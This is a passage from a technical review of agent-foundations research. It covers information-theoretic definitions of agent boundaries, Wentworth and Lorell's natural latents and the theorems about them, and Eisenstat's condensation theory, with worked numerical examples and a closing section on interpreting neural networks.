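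Agents that use either device eventually play what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective equilibrium. Each agent does the best it can according to its beliefs, and nothing it experiences contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never tries.

AIXI cannot predict that its own behaviour will change after its processor overheats. A self-predicting agent can, because the universes it considers can include the agent itself, but it ignores this prediction if it plans as if it will control all its later actions. All the agents since AIXI, except Orseau and Ring's, also receive a history already divided into actions and percepts. Orseau and Ring gave up that division and acknowledge that the boundary between their agent and its environment "may quickly blur or disappear".

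### Looking for the boundary

One information-theoretic way to define the missing boundary is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket for an interior V if, once B is known, V carries no information about the remaining variables E, that is, if I(V;E|B) = 0. For a robot, B might be the current states of its sensors and motors.

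This definition fails for an agent with memory if all the variables describe a single moment. Suppose a robot looks at a coin, sees heads and turns away. Its memory still shares 1 bit with the coin, but its sensors and motors no longer do, so I(V;E|B) is 1 bit and B is not a blanket.

Andrew Critch's 2022 essays on boundaries avoid this by asking what flows from one moment to the next. Critch divides the world into an interior V, an active boundary A (such as motors), a passive boundary P (such as sensors) and an environment E. If a prime marks the next moment, the leaks are

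- inward: I(V′,A′ ; E | V,A,P);
- outward: I(P′,E′ ; V | A,P,E).

A boundary is perfect if it has no leaks. The world then affects the interior only through P, and the interior affects the world only through A. AIXI has such a boundary by assumption. The robot's memory of the coin causes no leak, because the remembered bit was already in V.

The outward leak also measures the failure in Soares's game. If the robot is equally likely to be reversing the hash or not, and the box's thermometer always shows which, 1 bit leaks out without passing through the motors.

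The number of bits doesn't measure how serious a leak is. If a hammer has a 1% chance of destroying the robot's processor at each step, the inward leak is about 0.08 bits per step. A stray particle with the same chance of flipping one unimportant bit produces the same figure.

A deeper problem is that both leaks can be zero even when the region contains no agent. In a cellular automaton where each cell depends only on its neighbours, any region can be surrounded by two nested rings of cells, an inner ring A and an outer ring P. In a single step, nothing outside can affect the interior or A without going through P, and nothing inside can affect P or the environment without going through A. Both leaks are therefore zero for every region. If a robot rolls out of the region, they stay zero even though only empty floor remains inside. Requiring the interior to hold lasting information would exclude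 the empty floor but not a rock.

Attaching the variables to the robot's parts solves the problem of movement because the variables move with the robot, but someone must already have identified the robot and must also decide what counts as a part. Suppose an engineer replaces the robot's memory chip with a new one that holds the same 1,000 bits. If V means "whatever is stored in the memory slot", nothing leaks, whereas 1,000 bits would leak in if the new chip held 1,000 unrelated random bits. If V means the original piece of silicon, the removed chip still counts as the interior, and the new chip that drives the motors counts as part of the environment.

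Copying a robot's memory makes the leak measure and Pearl's condition disagree. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 random bits, and a technician reads them through a service port and loads them into a second robot. If the port isn't part of A, the copying leaks 1,000 bits. After that, the outward leak is zero as long as the two robots stay synchronized, even if the first robot's heat reveals everything it computes, because the environment already contains all of it. But under Pearl's condition, the blanket fails completely, because the two memories share 1,000 bits that the sensors and motors don't account for. For Meulemans and colleagues' agents, those shared bits are useful evidence about what the other robot will do.

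Neither definition determines whether the two robots are separate agents or one agent in two places. One can draw a boundary around each robot, or draw a single boundary that puts both memories in V and both sets of motors in A. The second boundary may leak less.

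## Latent variables that different agents would share

To transfer a goal from one agent's model to another's, someone has to find a variable in the second model that corresponds to the one the goal refers to. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry that there may not be one, because two theories can make identical predictions but have quite different contents.

In practice, concepts often match. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the possible meanings before hearing the word. Engineers can also merge separately trained neural networks with some success. Wentworth and Lorell looked for a condition that would guarantee a match between latent variables, which are not in the data but help explain it. Their condition needs only ordinary entropies, whereas Benson-Tilsen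 had tried to match parts of models using a bounded predictor.

### The telephone theorem

The work grew out of Wentworth's telephone theorem (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version after n whispers, with each version depending only on the one before. By the data-processing inequality, the mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises as n grows. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and the information about M₀ lost with each whisper approaches zero.

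Suppose the message is one random bit and each player passes on the wrong bit 1% of the time. After one whisper, 0.92 bits of information about the original remain, and after 100 whispers, only 0.013 bits remain. But if the message is made of words and every player keeps the number of words the same, the last player still knows how many words the original had, even if the words themselves are garbled.

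If a whisper loses no information about M₀, then Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ must give the same probabilities for M₀, written fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁). These probabilities are therefore a conserved quantity, which anyone can calculate from either message. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules, but the energy, volume and number of molecules stay fixed, so those are the quantities that help with long-term predictions.

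The conservation only has to become exact in the limit. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third, throws the third away, cuts two more to match each new piece, and so on. Every cut has a random error with standard deviation σ, so no length is passed on exactly. But the average length changes less with each generation, because each one averages over twice as many errors as the last. The average of a very late generation still estimates the original string's length as well as one measurement with error σ.

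*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review by outside researchers, formally proves the theorem and criticises the wider research programme for its limited progress and unclear relevance to alignment. The theorem covers only infinitely long chains. If each player miscopied the bit once in a billion times, the message would eventually vanish, but a line of a million players would pass it on almost perfectly. The chain must also include every route that information can take. If players can ask the first player to repeat the message, each Mₙ must include the first player's memory.

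### Mediation and redundancy

In the box of gas, someone could measure the temperature in any region and get nearly the same answer. Wentworth and Lorell's definition builds on this. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent, to within an error of ε bits, if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε. Once Λ is known, the observations carry almost no information about each other.
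- **Redundancy:** H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε. Either observation alone almost determines Λ.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. It can be estimated from any one region, and because molecular motion is chaotic, once the temperature is known, the details of that region provide almost no further information about a distant one.

Redundancy has a strong and a weak form, which differ only when there are more than two observations. Strong redundancy requires each observation alone to almost determine Λ, so H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i. Weak redundancy only requires the remaining observations to almost determine Λ when any one is missing, so H(Λ|all except Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

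### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and someone flips the coin 1,000 times. Let Λ be the side that comes up more often. Any 999 of the flips leave only about 0.001 bits of uncertainty about Λ, so weak redundancy holds. But a single flip leaves 0.81 bits, so strong redundancy fails. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes the usual remedy of grouping the flips into two or three large batches and treating each batch as one observation.

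Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, whose two batches may well have different majorities. The uncertainty rises to about 0.18 bits with 100 flips per batch, 0.77 bits with three, and 0.92 bits with one, which is hardly better than guessing.

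The winning side is therefore redundant across large batches, but it is a poor mediator. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits of information because each gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias. Knowing the winning side leaves about 2.9 of those bits unexplained.

The coin's bias, Λ, is a perfect mediator between two batches of flips, X₁ and X₂, since the flips are independent once it is known. But no batch can determine all of the bias's infinitely many digits, so H(Λ|X₁) is infinite. A milder test of redundancy is I(Λ;X₂|X₁), the information the second batch adds about Λ once the first is known. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) shows that this approaches half a bit as the batches grow, because a second batch of equal size halves the variance of the estimate, which always adds ½ log₂ 2 bits.

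*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* avoids the infinite digits by using the bias "to reasonable precision". Coarser rounding makes the result easier to recover from one batch but leaves more of the information shared between batches unexplained. As the batches grow, this shared information grows without limit, but neither error has to grow if the rounding gets finer at the right rate. The rounded bias is a good natural latent for large batches because its errors, though they do not go to zero, are small compared with the information it explains.

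### Why natural latents match

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ is an exact mediator and either observation exactly determines R, so R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself given Λ. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so each value of Λ fixes the value of R.

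With errors, the same argument gives

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

For the coin, let Λ be the bias and R the side that won in the first batch. The first two terms are zero, since the bias mediates exactly and the first batch determines its own winner. The third is 0.058 bits, so the bias must determine the winner to within 0.058 bits. (The true figure is about 0.04.)

Natural latents are unique in the sense that any two contain the same information, exactly or approximately, whatever form they take in the two models. Each is both a mediator and redundant, so each determines the other.

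Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observations X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, if every mediator Bob could use determines Alice's latent, then her latent is redundant. Bob could use X₁ as his mediator, because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. The same argument with X₂ shows that it must also be a function of X₂, so it satisfies the redundancy condition.

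Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. A natural latent over two parts of the world can be recovered from any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and explains all the interactions between them. This would be a partial answer to ontological crises, since an agent whose goal refers to a natural latent could find that latent again in its improved model.

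However, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that it can be computed efficiently. Suppose Bob's latent is the result of applying a one-way permutation to Alice's. It still mediates perfectly and determines hers, but no efficient program could recover hers from it. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Each natural latent covers only one set of observations, whereas the related theory of condensation handles many overlapping sets together.

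### How often natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some variable that each observation determines also explains everything the two observations have in common. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects this condition to two measures from the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner measured the largest variable that each observation determines, and Aaron Wyner measured the least information that an exact mediator must contain. The mutual information always lies between these two measures, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

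A little noise makes them differ. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip, and let X₂ be a fresh flip with some probability and a copy of X₁ otherwise. The values below are in bits.

| Chance of replacement | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |

With 1% noise, nothing that varies can be calculated with certainty from each flip alone, so there is no exact natural latent. X₁ is still a good approximate one, because it mediates exactly between the flips and X₂ determines it to within 0.045 bits.

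How small the errors can get depends on the observations. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* proves a rule that holds for any latent and any two observations:

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error in its milder form, which equals the information in the latent beyond what the observations share, plus any agreement the latent doesn't explain. For two observations with a joint normal distribution and correlation ρ, the post then finds the lowest possible combination of errors. If mediation must be exact, the larger redundancy error is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ), which approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. Allowing both kinds of error lowers the larger one to about a fifth of a bit.

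*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. This matters little for closely related views, because the shared information grows without limit as the correlation ρ approaches 1, while the smallest achievable error stays bounded. It matters more for weakly related views, such as those with ρ = 0.5, where the observations share only 0.21 bits and a latent that explains all the shared information has a redundancy error of at least 0.29 bits per observation.

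### Small mixtures

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows what can go wrong if they agree only approximately.

A million random bits, X₁, enter a channel, and a million bits, X₂, come out. A working channel copies its input, while a broken one outputs unrelated random bits. Alice assigns probability 2^(−50) to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working. The relative entropy between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million-bit messages.

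The whole message X₁, which contains a million bits, is a natural latent for Alice, while a constant, which contains no information, is one for Bob. Both latents have errors of around a billionth of a bit. A small relative entropy between two agents' predictions therefore does not guarantee that all their natural latents are similar.

Some readers doubted that this was a fault. A short scientific paper can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and its readers may then reasonably divide the brain into quite different parts. The objection has force here because, although a fifty-bit disagreement is small compared with the message, Alice and Bob are each more than 99.9999999999% sure of opposite things.

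Another reader suggested that a real agent would keep separate models of the working and the broken channel, along with a probability for each. That works well in this example if the latent is the message when the channel works and the word "broken" when it doesn't. For both agents, this latent mediates exactly and has negligible redundancy error. Alice and Bob then share a latent and disagree only about which value it probably has. The 2024 post gets a similar result with a general method called resampling, which builds a latent by drawing a fresh value for each observation given the others. The resulting latents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observations. The post also proves a bound for the general case, but it gets worse as the number of observations grows.

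*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) later proved that if a latent stays natural when the proportions of a mixture change, it is also natural for each distribution in the mixture. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, the 2025 theorems still aren't always robust to approximate agreement, but a version based on Solomonoff's theory is.

### Latents with random noise

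The milder test of redundancy allows a latent to contain irrelevant noise. Adding the result of an unrelated coin flip to a description of a gas's temperature raises H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) by 1 bit each, because neither region contains information about the flip. For the same reason, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) does not change. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that passes the milder test a stochastic natural latent, and one that passes the original test a deterministic natural latent.

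Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, because it is enough to find three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Deterministic ones have the simple uniqueness theorem. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with errors at most a constant factor larger, and they offered $500 for a proof. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* offered another $500 for answering a related question about redundant variables. A good enough answer to that question would have settled the conjecture too.

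In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof with a factor of about 9. Its first step replaced Λ with a new sample from P(Λ | X₂). The new latent depends on X₁ only through X₂, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* had argued that the other redundancy error would stay small. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that this argument was wrong, which invalidated the proof.

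*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved a version of the resampling step with a different measure of error, which compares each of two distributions with their average, but this did not rescue the main result. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reported partial progress made with Gillen, including that any function of the two observations has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂). These bounds are of little use unless the observations nearly determine each other.

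Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, and checked the proof in Lean. For any latent and any two observations with finitely many possible values, some function of the observations has a total deterministic error of at most 1,771 times the latent's total stochastic error. Others soon reduced the factor to 698 and then to 96. The best possible factor is at least 1.948, and Lorell expects it to be around 2. Another Lean proof covers any number of observations, with a factor that depends on how many there are.

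A stronger version of the conjecture is false. It says that some deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one, with a redundancy error larger by at most a constant factor. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip, X₂ is a copy of it with a 10% error rate, and a stochastic latent equals X₁ one time in 100 and is otherwise blank. This latent's mediation error is 0.526 bits, slightly below the 0.531 bits of a constant latent, and its redundancy errors total 0.0047 bits. Any function of X₁ and X₂ that mediates at least as well has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times as much. If the stochastic latent equaled X₁ only one time in a million, the ratio would be a million.

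A constant can always serve as a deterministic latent, with no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂). The proved factor of 96 therefore guarantees something better than a constant only if the stochastic latent's total error is below about 1% of the mutual information. For two batches of 1,000 flips, the coin's bias has a total error of about 1 bit, roughly a quarter of the 3.9 bits the batches share, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than a constant. If the factor were 2, the theorem would guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 2 bits, roughly half that of a constant.

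## Condensation

A natural latent accounts for what one set of observations has in common, but most data contain several overlapping kinds of shared structure. For example, all the words of a news story depend on its topic, while the words of one sentence also depend on each other. Condensation, which Sam Eisenstat proposed in 2025, is a theory of how to arrange many latent variables at once. Its main theorem is that two agents who arrange the same data well enough will have concepts that translate into each other.

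In Shannon's theory, the aim is the shortest code for all the data together, which can make single items hard to look up. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) gives the example of weather that is equally likely to be sunny, cloudy or rainy, so that each day carries 1.58 bits. Encoding each day separately in whole bits can't match that figure, so the best codes mix several days together. Looking up Tuesday's weather then means decoding other days as well. By contrast, a minus sign is enough by itself to show that a number is negative. Demski calls this property local relevance, and condensation is an attempt to define it.

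### Notebooks at an information desk

Demski starts explaining the theory with an information desk whose clerks rely on a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with one or more questions. A guest asks all of their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The clerk is penalized only for the amount of text fetched, not for reasoning about it.

Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another is about population dynamics, and both answers use differential equations. If each notebook has its own chapter on differential equations, a guest who asks both questions makes the clerk fetch that material twice. A third notebook on differential equations, tagged with both questions, avoids the duplication. Putting everything in one notebook would also avoid it, but the clerk would then have to fetch the entire notebook for even the smallest question.

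The example depends on guests asking several questions together. If they asked only one at a time, the desk could keep a separate, fully compressed answer to each question, and a shared notebook would save nothing.

### Givens, latents and scores

In the formal version, the answers are random variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which Eisenstat calls givens. They can be observations or concepts that an agent already has. The notebooks are latent variables. The latent L_B contributes only to the givens in the set B, so L_{1,3} contributes only to X₁ and X₃. There is one latent for every possible B, but most are usually constant and can be ignored. The latents that contribute to a given must together determine it.

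To answer a question about a set of givens A, one retrieves every L_B for which B and A overlap. There are two ways to add up the cost:

- The simple score is the sum of H(L_B) over the retrieved latents.
- The conditioned score is the sum of H(L_B | the latents above L_B), where the latents above L_B are those that contribute to everything in B and to something more.

The score is conditioned because anyone who retrieves L_B also retrieves everything above it. Someone writing a notebook on fluid mechanics can therefore assume that the reader has the one on differential equations.

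For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether three words are about animals or tools. Each word is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The table gives the scores of several arrangements in bits. For each arrangement, the two scores are equal.

| Arrangement | Any one word | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in its own latent | 2 | 4 | 6 |
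| Everything in L_{1,2,3} | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic in L_{1,2,3}, the choice within the topic in L_{1}, L_{2} and L_{3} | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic in L_{2,3}, with word 1 stored in full | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Joint entropy of the words | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The third arrangement matches the joint entropy for every question, and no arrangement can do better, because the retrieved latents determine X_A and so their joint entropy is at least H(X_A). That joint entropy is the sum of each latent's entropy given the latents already counted. If we count from the top down, we reach each L_B after everything above it, and perhaps after some other latents too. The conditioned score leaves out those other latents, so each of its terms is at least as large. The simple score conditions on nothing, so it is at least as large as the conditioned score. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) works through the definitions and proves the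 basic properties of the scores.

The two scores differ when a lower latent is easier to describe once a higher one is known. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of landing heads. The top latent records which kind of coin it is, and the lower latents are the flips. For ten flips, the simple score is 11 bits. The conditioned score is 5.69 bits, only 0.003 above the joint entropy of the flips, because ten flips almost always reveal the kind of coin. For one flip, the conditioned score is 1.47 bits and the entropy of the flip is 1 bit, because a single flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin.

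### Thirty-six points on a plane

Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang illustrate the scores with 36 points on a plane. The points always form four clusters in two groups, and the clusters within each group lie fairly close together. All the clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. Three kinds of model could generate these data.

A sequential model produces the points one at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones, so the first latent in effect contributes to all 36 points, the second to the last 35, and so on. A single-vector model, such as a generative adversarial network (a type of image generator), draws one random vector and turns it into all 36 points. A hierarchical model has one latent for the shape, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for each point.

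We can compare them roughly by assuming that positions are normally distributed and that each cluster has nine points. A group's centre takes 10 bits to record, a cluster's centre takes 6 more once the group is known, and a point takes 4 more once the cluster is known. The shape takes 1.6 bits. The approximate conditioned scores, in bits, are as follows.

| Question | Joint entropy | Sequential | Single vector | Hierarchical |
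|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last point | 10 | 176 | 176 | 22 |
| The last cluster | 46 | 176 | 176 | 54 |
| The first cluster | 46 | 46 | 176 | 54 |
| All 36 points | 176 | 176 | 176 | 190 |

The sequential model is perfect for any question about the first n points and very poor for most others. The single vector is good only for the question about all the points. The hierarchical model is never perfect, but its excess is always small in absolute terms. This excess is the uncertainty that remains about the retrieved latents once the points in question are known. One point gives only a rough idea of its cluster's centre and an even rougher idea of its group's. Recording the centres less exactly would reduce the excess, but the latents would then explain less of what the points share.

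### When two arrangements must agree

Eisenstat calls an arrangement a perfect condensation if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every possible question. He proved that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Every latent is a function of each given that it contributes to. A single example is enough to reveal it.
2. The latents depend on each other only through the hierarchy. Once everything above L_B is known, L_B carries no information about any latent that isn't below it.

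The animals and tools meet both conditions, since any one word reveals the topic and the choices within the topic are independent.

Eisenstat's correspondence theorem applies when two agents have perfect condensations of the same givens, with latents L and M. For every set B, the latent L_B together with everything above it determines M_B together with everything above it, and vice versa. L_B and M_B alone needn't match. In the example with words, one agent might record "dog" in L_{2}, while another records only "the second word on the topic's list" in M_{2}, which identifies the word only when combined with the topic.

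The proof uses the same idea as the theorem that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Take B = {1,2}, and let R be L_B together with everything above it. By the first condition, R is a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone. The M-latents that contribute to X₁ determine X₁ and therefore R, and those that contribute to X₂ likewise determine R. By the second condition, these two families of M-latents are independent given the latents they share, which are M_B and everything above it. The shared latents must therefore determine R. Repeating this step extends the proof to larger sets.

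Real arrangements are rarely perfect, so Eisenstat also proved an approximate version, which he calls the objectivity theorem. Its basic step can be written for two families of latents, F and G, and any variable R:

H(R | M_{F∩G}) ≤ H(R | M_F) + H(R | M_G) + I(M_F; M_G | M_{F∩G}).

To show that R doesn't depend on a particular latent M_C, we look at the givens to which M_C doesn't contribute. If they almost determine R, then so do the M-latents behind them, which don't include M_C. We repeat this for each unwanted latent and use the inequality to merge the results, which leaves a small family of latents that almost determines R. Each merge adds two kinds of error, one for imperfect recovery of R from the givens and one for dependence that the hierarchy doesn't explain. If information has leaked into neighbouring latents, we can keep those neighbours in the family, which makes the error smaller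 but the match less exact.

Some data have no good condensation because they contain information that exists only in combinations of the givens, and the hierarchy has no place for it. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips and let X₃ be their XOR. Any two of these variables are independent, so no latent that carries information can be recovered from each of them. If the three are stored separately, a question about all of them takes 3 bits, although their joint entropy is 2 bits. Storing X₁ and X₂ in one top latent reduces this to 2 bits, but a question about one variable then takes 2 bits instead of 1.

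Eisenstat regards his approach as less objective than Wentworth's because he wants to explain how agents can share concepts without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, since a perfect condensation, when one exists, determines the right latents up to translation.

### Natural latents as a special case

Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent as a variable that mediates between observations and can be recovered from each one alone. In 2026 Gillen and Chiang proved that any natural latent Λ gives a two-level condensation in which Λ is the top latent, each observation is its own bottom latent, and every other latent is constant. If Λ's mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε bits, the conditioned score exceeds the joint entropy by at most 2ε bits for every question.

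In the other direction, one good condensation contains many natural latents. For any subset of the givens, all the latents that contribute to at least two of them jointly form a weak natural latent, meaning one that can be recovered when any single observation is missing. For two points in the same cluster, it consists of the shape, the group's centre and the cluster's centre. For two points in different groups, it is only the shape.

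In the strong form of redundancy, the structure that a subset shares can be recovered from any single observation in it. This holds when all of that structure sits in latents that contribute to the whole subset. It can fail when a subset has two points from one cluster and one from a neighbouring cluster. The first cluster's centre is part of what the three points share, and it can be estimated from any two of them, but not from the neighbouring cluster's point alone.

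The uniqueness of natural latents follows from the correspondence theorem. If two agents each have an exact natural latent for the same observations, both latents can serve as the top of a perfect condensation. Nothing lies above the top, so each latent determines the other. Condensation is more general because it also covers the smaller pieces. Its guarantee about them is weaker, since a piece may match only together with everything above it.

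### Almost perfect condensation

The requirement that one observation reveal each latent rules out even the bias of a coin. Eisenstat relaxed it in 2026 with a definition that he calls almost perfect condensation, and which he says is still somewhat arbitrary. It has three conditions, with a threshold k and a small error ε:

- **Size.** The number of latents that vary is limited.
- **Reconstruction.** Any set that includes more than k of the givens to which a latent contributes determines that latent to within ε bits.
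- **Markov.** For any two families of latents F and G that include everything above their members, I(L_F; L_G | L_{F∩G}) ≤ ε.

A further condition, called well-separatedness, says that two latents must contribute to clearly different givens. For any two, at least one must contribute to more than k givens that the other doesn't affect. (Latents that contribute to only one given are exempt.)

Eisenstat's example uses dice with unknown biases. Suppose there are ten dice, each observation is the sum from rolling two of them, and every pair is rolled 100 times. This gives 4,500 observations, with each die contributing to 900 and sharing 100 with each other die. The latents are the ten biases, to some reasonable precision, plus whatever is peculiar to each observation. One sum gives little information about either die, but several hundred sums of the same die with various partners are enough to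 estimate its bias. The partners must vary because sums from a single pair could never show which of the two dice was loaded.

If two almost perfect condensations of the same data are both well separated, Eisenstat expects their latents to match one to one. If only one is well separated, each of its latents matches a group of latents in the other. Without any separation, each latent in one condensation is still determined by a small set of latents in the other. He says that theorems like these can be proved, but he has not yet published a full statement. A sketch of the argument for descriptions made of strings proves two special cases and suggests that the one-to-one match may need another assumption, such as that every latent is necessary.

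These conditions don't mention retrieval costs, and Eisenstat asked whether they could be connected to the scores. A proof from the Iliad fellowship, a research programme, did so by splitting the excess of the conditioned score over the joint entropy into two parts. Neither part can be negative:

excess = (dependence between latents that the hierarchy doesn't explain) + H(retrieved latents | the givens in question).

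The first part is the relative entropy between the true distribution of the retrieved latents and a distribution in which each latent depends only on those above it. For the single coin flip, the first part is zero and the second part is the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin.

Small excesses imply the reconstruction and Markov conditions, but not the limit on size. The converse requires a stronger form of reconstruction. An almost perfect condensation guarantees nothing about questions that involve k givens or fewer, so their scores can be poor. For example, retrieving one sum of two dice requires retrieving both biases, although the sum reveals little about them. Low scores are therefore the stricter standard, and the dice example doesn't meet it even though two agents would agree on the biases. This suggests that the amount of information retrieved, which motivates the theory, isn't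 quite what makes concepts shared.

### Random walks and magnets

Almost perfect condensation works best when latents differ clearly in size. Eisenstat considers a picture of a tree, with one latent for its overall position and shape and others for its branches. The tree's latent affects the pixels of every branch, so it counts as separate from a branch's latent only if more than k of the tree's pixels lie outside that branch. The reconstruction condition then requires those outside pixels to reveal the tree's overall shape, which they may not do if the branch makes up much of the tree. This problem disappears if the tree is much larger than any of its branches, because the pixels outside a branch are then enough to show the tree's shape.

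The number of observations is also a crude measure of how much they reveal. A region's outline is easier to infer from a hundred pixels spread over the region than from a hundred pixels side by side. Eisenstat suggests replacing the threshold k with a looser relation, such as "every point of the region is near some observed pixel". The theorem still holds, but someone has to choose the relation, and two agents might choose differently.

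A random walk, in which a walker moves one unit up or down at random at each step, has structure at every scale. One can build a hierarchy by taking the position at a moment near the middle as the top latent, then the position at a moment within each half as the latents below it, and so on. Given the position at any moment, the walk before that moment is independent of the walk after it, so the Markov condition holds exactly for any choice of moments.

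Two agents who cut in different places will have different latents. In a walk of 1,024 steps, suppose one agent first cuts at step 512 and the other at step 500. The position at step 512 has about 5.5 bits of entropy. Knowing the position at step 500 reduces this to 2.8 bits, and also knowing the position at a lower cut, at step 516, would reduce it to 1.8. So no single latent of the second agent matches the first agent's top latent, but a few of them together come close. Eisenstat expects this few-to-one correspondence in general, and asks whether it is the best possible.

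He raises the same question about the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. Near a critical temperature, large patches of magnets pointing one way contain smaller patches pointing the other way, which contain still smaller patches. Physicists describe such a system by averaging over blocks of various sizes, and they can choose the blocks in many ways. A good theory of shared concepts should explain how descriptions based on different choices are related. Condensation does not yet do this, which is a significant gap because everyday objects also come in many sizes.

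### Descriptions made of whole bits

Eisenstat's theorems concern random variables, but an agent often has a single body of data and no agreed distribution. An algorithmic version uses strings and programs, as Kolmogorov complexity does. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a main program that can look up other strings in a list and must output every observation along with its location. To score a question about some of the observations, one deletes as many strings as possible while the program still gets those observations right, then adds up the lengths of what remains.

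A good arrangement for a picture of two red squares on a black background would have a main program that handles the background, a string for the idea of a red square, and a string for each particular square. Producing one pixel of a square takes the program and two strings, which together contain far more information than the pixel does. Producing the entire square takes the same program and strings, so the score for that question is nearly the best possible.

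The method fails for a random sequence in which 70% of the bits are ones. Each bit carries about 0.88 bits of information, so 1,000 of them should take about 881 bits. The natural arrangement has one string that records the 70% and a separate string for each bit. But a string that distinguishes 0 from 1 is at least one bit long, so the separate strings take 1,000 bits and recording the 70% saves nothing. The only way to save space is to store the bits in blocks. Each block of 100 takes around 88 bits, and someone who wants to know a single bit of the sequence has to retrieve all 88.

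*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a repair that it attributes to Eisenstat. The top string specifies a probability distribution over the other strings, and each of those counts as log(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is its probability, whatever its actual length. A one then counts as 0.51 bits and a zero as 1.74, for an average of 0.88. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski proposes something similar, an alphabet whose symbols count as different numbers of bits, much as a 1 is quicker to write by hand than an 8. The symbols' probabilities must add to 1, so counting one symbol as fewer bits means counting others as more. Demski isn't sure how to work out the details. The repair makes hand-built examples harder to analyse, and it matters little for concepts much larger than one bit.

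### Interpreting neural networks

If the theorem applied to neural networks, researchers would have reason to expect that well-chosen features of a network are not just artefacts of the method that found them. Demski suggests that researchers could treat a network's internal activity as the givens and look for a good condensation of it, or design new kinds of network that store information in condensed form from the start.

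The theory scores arrangements but gives no procedure for finding ones that score well. An exploratory experiment in 2026 applied the score to features found by existing methods. It compared sparse autoencoders, which describe activity using many features with only a few active at once, with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. Random directions served as a control.

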